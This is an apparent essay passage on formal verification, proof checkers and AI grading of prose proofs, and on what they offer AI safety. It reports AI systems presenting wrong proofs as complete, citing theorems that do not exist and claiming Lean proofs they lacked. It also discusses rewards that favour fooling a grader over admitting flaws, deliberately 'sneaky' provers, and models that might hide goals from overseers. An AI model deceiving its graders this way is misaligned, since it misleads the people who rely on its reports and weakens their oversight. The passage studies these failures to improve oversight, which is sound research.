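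Vempaty and colleagues measured how often verified code has a weak specification or none. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method for writing programs in Dafny. On 164 simple programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the output should be, so Dafny had confirmed only lesser properties, such as that the program finishes. The fault lies in treating the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness, not in the published method, which relied on running examples to test the output.

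The researchers' own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. In 6,870 attempts at VeriContest's LeetCode problems, it produced 1,545 fully verified programs, of which 229 failed hidden tests. Some of those failures may come from errors in translation or in the tests. Of the 1,316 programs that passed, only 535 also had specifications that met VeriContest's requirements, which include rejecting known wrong answers. Models newer than Opus 4.7 may do better, but a better prover would not fix the specifications that failed.

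Most existing software has no formal specification for a prover to check it against. Cade Metz, reporting for The New York Times on startups that want to use Lean to verify the world's software, explains that someone must first write down how each application should behave, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it. Galois counts writing specifications among the costs a client pays before seeing any benefit. AI systems can draft specifications, as Leanstral did for the 57 repositories, but Leanstral's false alarms suggest people will have to review many of the drafts.

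### Bugs in the checker

Even a faithful statement gives no protection if the proof checker accepts an invalid proof. The most serious bugs let someone prove a contradiction, from which every statement follows. Agda, a proof assistant popular with type theory researchers, has a public list of such bugs. When *Lies, Damned Lies and Proofs* appeared, the list had 9 open entries and 74 closed ones. These counts do not show that Agda is less reliable than Lean, since projects differ in what they count, how closely people look for bugs and which experimental features they include.

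People who write proofs by hand rarely hit these bugs by accident, and the essay says no case came to mind in which one had misled an overconfident user of AI. It predicts that the risk will grow as AI tools become more capable, in line with Tao's warning about reinforcement learning and backdoors. Some proof assistants also have deliberate exceptions to checking. ACL2 lets users mark code as trusted, and the essay uses this to get a "proof" that 1 + 1 = 3. Dafny has a similar label that tells it to accept a claim without checking.

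In the comments, one Lean user knew of no holes in its kernel but pointed out that a Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles. This user writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible and searches AI-written files for code that changes how Lean interprets them. Another reader recommended comparator, the tool Lean's developers built for untrusted proofs.

Serbanuta and colleagues took some of the same precautions. Their agents could change only the proof, not a single character of the statement. The system rejected any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones and checked each accepted proof again in a clean copy. It relied on Lean's own kernel, without the independent checkers that people ran on the Riemann proof. Lean does allow independent checking, whereas Verus reports only its solver's result, which nobody can check again outside Verus.

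### Dickson and Omohundro on proofs about the world

Miranda suggests that most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be written formally. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this will not happen soon for the AI threats that matter most. He is responding partly to *Provably safe systems*, in which Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark proposed proving that machines such as drones and DNA synthesisers are safe.

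Dickson argues mainly that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as a model does. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The verification showed that certain internal errors would not make the code fail, but it did not show that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

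Many harms are much harder to model than a landing. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require defining harm and predicting what the sequence does in a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may not even have a workable definition, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Dickson adds that a proof about a machine does not show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, since the physical machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor.

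Omohundro agreed with most of the specific comments but drew different conclusions. He argued that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones whose safety is provable. He thought that physics already has complete laws for everyday conditions, and that each branch of engineering has formal models that people can put into Lean. He wanted software without security holes, hardware that does not leak secrets, and controls on the computers that AI runs on, which is a narrower aim than proving that an AI will behave well. An untrusted AI could then submit a design with a proof, and a trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the design.

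Another commenter thought Dickson had overstated what the DNA proposal required. A synthesiser that provably won't make certain pathogens needs only a list of them and a way to recognise them, not a simulation of the human body. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but the machine could still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to list.

Omohundro's reply about physics is less convincing. Knowing the basic laws does not give engineers a model they can compute with, and one commenter observed that engineers mostly rely on measurements and wide safety margins. The same difficulty arises in software, as an example from that discussion shows. A programmer can prove that a program never overruns its own memory, but proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database would require describing every way other systems can go wrong. *Formal Verification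 is Overrated* makes the related objection that when a proof relies on a model of the world, someone still has to show that the model is accurate enough.

Dickson and Omohundro disagree less about software. Dickson expects code verification to be worthwhile for AI systems that may come to run power plants and water treatment, and Omohundro's main concern is protecting infrastructure from attack. The Nitro engine is an example of what both want. However, the engine would not stop an AI that causes harm without breaking into anything, for instance by persuading people. Omohundro also accepted that an AI might hide and gather resources outside the protected infrastructure, which he called a potentially huge problem.

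### Attackers can use provers too

Better provers may also help attackers reason about software. When Leanstral proves that a program lacks a property, the proof may reveal an input that makes the program fail. The developer can use that input to fix the bug, but an attacker may find the bug first and exploit it. Both can run Leanstral because it is free to download.

Attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw, so a program can still be vulnerable if its developers prove 99 of the 100 properties that matter for security. Attackers can also look for weaknesses that the proof does not cover. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits change in neighbouring cells. A proof that assumes memory keeps what the program stored offers no protection against this attack.

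Defenders gain more than attackers from the ability to prove things. An attacker can confirm that an attack works by trying it, but a defender needs a proof to show that no attack exists, because testing always leaves some inputs untried. Metz reports that leading AI systems can already find and exploit flaws at great speed, and this ability does not depend on writing Lean. A completed proof rules out a whole class of flaws, however good attackers become at searching for them.

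This favours defence in the long run for systems that developers have verified. Until then, attackers can use stronger AI immediately against old software, while defenders have to write specifications, prove that the software meets them and often redesign it. Omohundro expected this transition to be very difficult, with older systems exposed because they weren't designed for verification. How much security improves will therefore depend on how quickly developers adopt verified software, and a better prover removes only one of the obstacles to adoption.

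### How much of the yield needs a specialised prover

The choice between formal and informal work depends partly on whether these benefits require AI that specialises in Lean. Serbanuta and colleagues tested nine general-purpose models on ten theorems from their set, at five reasoning-effort settings. Four of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, proved all ten at every setting. Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest current Claude model, proved all ten at four settings, for roughly $0.50 to $1 each. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, proved none at any setting.

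Ten theorems are a small sample, but larger tests gave similar results. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its lowest setting, proved all 50 of the theorems on which Opus had spent the longest. When the researchers ran the whole benchmark again, the inexpensive GPT-6 Luna proved 1,146 of the 1,325 theorems and Opus proved the rest. The recorded cost was $643, compared with $1,792 for Opus alone, but the $643 omits some Luna sessions whose costs were not recorded.

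Specialised provers may still be cheaper for some work. Mistral AI tested Leanstral on tasks from a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, allowing eight attempts at each. Leanstral scored 43.2 per cent at a seventh of the cost of Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.6 per cent. But Opus 4.6 is older than the models in Asymptotic's study, and that study included no specialised prover, so the two sets of results do not show which kind of model is cheaper now. Leanstral's open weights also suit companies that cannot send their code to an outside provider.

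The general-purpose models did depend on other products of formal work, including Lean's kernel to check their proofs and a translator to turn Rust into Lean. For 27 of the 1,007 problems, the researchers had to rewrite the program or part of its specification because their tools lacked features such as a model of decimal arithmetic or support for text characters. Better translation tools, rather than a stronger prover, would have helped with those problems.

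The kernel's guarantee covers proofs by general-purpose models too, but not the specifications they write. In Asymptotic's study, agents running on Opus 5.5 restated 239 of the specifications that the automatic translator could not handle. Test suites confirmed 658 of the 1,007 restated specifications, and for the rest the researchers relied largely on review by an AI agent. They report that the reviews found no errors. Miranda wanted to leave this part of the work to people, and doing it well requires understanding both English and code, which a system that only writes Lean proofs does not need to do.

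## Evidence that work on natural-language proofs also serves safety

Like specifications, most of what people want from AI is work that a kernel cannot judge. A safety plan or a research summary, for example, comes with no formal statement, so somebody has to read the argument and judge it. If AI systems produce more of this work than people can read, other models will have to help judge it.

The strongest case for informal mathematical AI is that prose proofs are a good place to learn how to grade arguments written in ordinary language. Experts usually agree on whether a prose proof is right, and for some theorems Lean can settle the question. Researchers can therefore measure how often a grader is wrong, which is much harder to do with safety plans.

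### A proof writer, a grader and a check on the grader

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain how DeepSeek trained a model to write prose proofs, with another model's judgement as the reward:

1. **Experts score some proofs.** The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.
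2. **A grader learns to match the experts.** It lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score. Its reward is 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's.
3. **A second model checks the grader's reasons.** Without this check, the grader could earn full reward by correctly scoring a bad proof 0 while citing an invented mistake. The second model learned from experts' ratings of the grader's analyses, and its verdict became part of the grader's reward. By its measure, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before.
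4. **The writer learns from the grader.** It produces a proof and an assessment of that proof. The grader's score for the proof supplies 76 per cent of the reward, and the self-assessment supplies the other 24 per cent.
5. **The grader learns from the writer's new proofs.** As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find. The grader therefore analyses each new proof many times, and repeated checks confirm or dismiss the problems it reports. A proof with no confirmed problem gets a 1, and unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely.

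The finished model can both write and grade proofs. On hard problems, it writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then revises the best of them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passes all 64 checks. Experts who marked the results found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

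Systems from 2026 have done better at the IMO, but DeepSeekMath-V2 is still useful evidence because its developers published the method. It shows that a model can reach this level with rewards from a prose grader. Some of the paper's other results are weaker evidence. For example, DeepSeek's own grader judged the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems, and DeepSeek had trained its proof-writing model to score well with that grader.

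### When the grader misses a mistake

The self-assessment is meant to make the writer admit its errors. The table applies the paper's formula to several cases, assuming that the second check fully approves of the self-assessment:

| Proof | Grader's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed, and the grader notices | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed, and the grader notices | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
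| Flawed, but the grader misses it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed, but the grader misses it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

Admitting a flaw raises the writer's score if the grader notices the flaw and lowers it if the grader misses it. The formula rewards agreement with the grader, which is the same as honesty only when the grader is right. Training reinforces whatever scores well, and that could include a confident phrase that happens to distract the grader from a gap, even if the writer has no intention to deceive.

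The second check does not catch flaws that the grader overlooks, because it examines only those the grader reports. Repeated grading helps more. If each of 64 independent checks had a 10 per cent chance of catching a flaw, the flaw would escape them all about once in 850 times. But the checks all come from one model, and a mistake that it never recognises would pass every time. The writer also starts each round of training as a copy of the grader, so the two may miss the same mistakes.

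Shao and colleagues report that the automatic scores agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no error rate. The experts' marks on the competition problems are better evidence that the model had not simply learned to fool its automatic grader. The model fully solved 20 of the 24 problems from three competitions, and on the others it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. This is reassuring for competition mathematics, where solutions are short and use familiar methods.

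Lean would allow a larger test. Researchers could collect statements disproved in Lean, translate them faithfully into prose, and reward a writer for producing "proofs" of them that the grader accepts. Every accepted proof would be wrong, so no expert would have to check it. The researchers could see whether the grader became easier or harder to fool during training. They would need to mix in true theorems so that the grader could not succeed by rejecting everything. The test would still not measure how often the grader accepts bad proofs of true theorems.

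### OpenAI's prover-verifier games

A year before DeepSeek's paper, researchers at OpenAI deliberately trained a model to fool a grader. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used school word problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, predicted whether they were correct.

The prover had two roles: "helpful", in which it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and "sneaky", in which it earned them for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture of solutions from the earlier rounds. They knew when the verifier had been wrong because a program compared every answer with an answer key, which DeepSeek's writer did not have during training.

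The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers also tested whether solutions that were easier for a small model to check were easier for people too, by giving human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. For comparison, they trained another prover only to get the right answer. It solved the most problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately.

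The contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work as training continued. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

Other findings are relevant to DeepSeek's method. In one variant, the prover had no assigned role and earned rewards only for convincing the verifier. The verifiers generally became more robust, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this human test had design flaws. The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions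 were hard for people to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. DeepSeek's writer and grader are the same size, and the writer's score for a proof depends only on the grader, so a proof that satisfies the grader may be no easier for a person to check.

The improvement in human judgement is the most useful result here for safety, because it suggests that a weak model can stand in for a human reader during training. However, the evidence comes from one set of easy problems, and the researchers did not test whether the prover wrote more readable solutions in other fields.

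### Ten research problems in February

Research mathematics is a harder test of oversight, because few people can check the work. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. They had already solved each one, usually in five pages or less, but had not posted the answers online. They encrypted the answers and released them on 13 February 2026, about a week after the questions. Anyone could try the problems with any AI system, and nobody formally graded the attempts.

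In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis quotes another mathematician, Daniel Litt, who estimated that the AI systems had solved six to eight of the problems if all attempts counted. They had also produced a lot of nonsense, including wrong solutions that came with claims of a Lean proof. Litt found only one credible formalization, which a person had organised by hand.

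Litt added that OpenAI did not know which of its own solutions were correct. Although OpenAI had some of the strongest models in the world and good reason to check their work, it relied on outside mathematicians to identify the correct proofs. By then, AI was better at writing research proofs than at judging them.

### Thirty referees for 39 solutions

The second round was more formal. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, collected ten new problems and ran four AI systems on them themselves, with no human help during the attempts. Thirty specialists then refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. At least two of them read each solution, and the editors gave a final verdict:

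| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil returned nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, and faults also disrupted Momus. Counting the first two columns as passes, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. The problems were harder than a typical sample, because the organisers had first tried them on several leading models, and none solved any. The systems also date from May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported much harder results.

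More computation helped ProofCouncil but not Moonshot, though both used GPT-5.5 Pro as their main model. On the nine problems that ProofCouncil completed, it passed six, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone passed four at about a thirtieth of the cost. Moonshot cost even more than ProofCouncil but passed no more problems than ChatGPT.

Checking the solutions took a lot of expert time. The referees met at Harvard for two days. If all 30 spent both days checking, each solution took about a day and a half of a specialist's time, not counting the editors' work. At that rate, refereeing the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October would take about 1,100 working days. ChatGPT's ten solutions cost an average of about $12 each to produce, far less than a day and a half of a specialist's time is worth.

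*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes First Proof as an independent assessment. The project has accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic but does not use them to pay the editors, and it published the solutions, referee reports and logs.

### Confident proofs that failed

No system solved the fourth problem, which concerns how much a map between four-dimensional boxes must stretch surfaces. ChatGPT submitted a short proof that relied on a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The quoted theorem was almost the same as the statement to be proved, and it does not appear in Guth's paper.

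ChatGPT's mistake in the fifth problem was harder to find. The task was to decide whether a certain random process can have more than one stable long-run distribution. ChatGPT claimed a complete proof that it cannot, but at the crucial step it used a result that holds "almost everywhere" (with possible exceptions of probability zero) as if it held everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would find this error difficult to isolate. The conclusion was right, and ProofCouncil proved it by a new method that impressed the referees.

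The referees found that many solutions explained routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, often by calling them standard or citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. This is bad for oversight because someone who checked a few passages at random would mostly find careful work and might trust the rest.

Other failures were disclosed. ProofCouncil made clear that its answer to the fourth problem was incomplete, and Moonshot acknowledged the gap in its answer to the fifth. The difference in disclosure may come partly from the prompts. OpenAI told ChatGPT not to return "until a complete proof is achieved". DeepSeek tells its model that it may report unresolved problems and that the worst response is a wrong proof presented as correct. Neither project tested how much the wording matters.

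Lean would have exposed these errors. A Lean proof can't use a theorem from the literature unless someone has proved it in Lean or explicitly added it as an assumption. DeepSeek's grading rules similarly deny full marks to any proof that relies on a cited result without proving it. But research papers depend on citations, so a grader for research has to decide whether each cited source supports the claim. That skill would also be useful for judging many kinds of work outside mathematics.

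### Correct proofs that explain little

A correct proof can also be of little use to a reader. Bessis argues that mathematics exists to give people understanding, and that theorems are mainly a way to measure it. When people prove a hard theorem, they usually have to invent concepts that make the proof intelligible, at least to themselves. An AI system may be able to prove the theorem without inventing such concepts.

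Bessis's main example is Math Inc.'s Lean proof of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The proof has about 200,000 lines, and by his account nobody doubts that it is correct. But for it to be useful in Mathlib, somebody would have to make its definitions and lemmas general enough, by hand, for others to build on. Bessis thinks few people will want to do this, because Math Inc. has already received the credit for formalising the theorem. He expects formal mathematics to split into an intelligible library and a collection of theorems that Lean has verified but whose proofs nobody understands.

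Bessis also imagined a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the first version that Alpöge released in November was more than eight times as long. However, his argument is about the value of mathematics, and how much it matters for safety depends on what the proof is for. A company that wants to know whether a program can leak a customer's data needs a true theorem about the program, so an unreadable proof is good enough. But such a proof may add very little for a researcher who wants an explanation of why training makes a model behave in a certain way.

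Prose proofs are not always better in this respect. In the second batch of First Proof, referees accepted ChatGPT's solution to the sixth problem as essentially flawless, but one said it had "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Another found Moonshot's correct proof of the same result difficult to check line by line. None of the solutions to two geometric problems included a diagram, though specialists would expect one. But the referees thought ChatGPT's solution to the first problem was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human one. A model can write a readable explanation in prose, but rewarding it only for correctness does not encourage it to do so.

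A readable proof also reveals little about the model that wrote it. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish between a solution that people can check and an account of how the model reached it. Safety researchers want that account too, because a model's working might show that it is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. But rewarding a model for working that looks good could teach it to hide such a goal. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable solution. This would make the solution easier to check but leave the original working as hard to read as before.

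### From proofs to other kinds of work

The experiments give some evidence that oversight methods transfer within mathematics. Solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check, and a grader trained on a limited number of expert scores could score new proofs without further expert scores. Neither OpenAI's nor DeepSeek's study tested its grader outside mathematics, so the hope that the same methods will help people oversee code, research or safety plans is still untested.

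Some of the skills could plausibly carry over. The referees complained most often about unsupported citations and missing arguments at crucial steps, which also occur in ordinary reports. A grader also has to notice when an argument answers a different question, as when Moonshot proved a weaker theorem than the one in the fourth problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the referees' verdicts from the second batch to test automatic checkers of prose proofs, and includes a separate step that compares the theorem proved with the assigned problem.

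Everything needed to judge a proof is in the proof and the mathematics it cites, while a safety plan may depend on how people behave or on experiments that nobody has done. A grader trained on proofs could become good at finding gaps in reasoning but remain poor at noticing false assumptions about the world. Researchers could measure this by planting errors of both kinds in technical reports and comparing a grader trained on proofs with a copy of the same model that spent equal computation on unrelated text.

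If the proof-trained grader did better, informal mathematics would have a higher safety yield than it now appears to have. But its spillover would rise too, because developers could use the grader's scores to train models on tasks that currently lack a reliable reward. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, informal work had a yield of 2.5 and a spillover of 4 at the halfway point. If the grader added 1 to the yield and 2 to the spillover, the ratio of yield to spillover would fall from about 0.63 to 0.58. By this measure, the grader would strengthen the case for informal work only if it added less than 1.6 units of spillover for each unit of yield.
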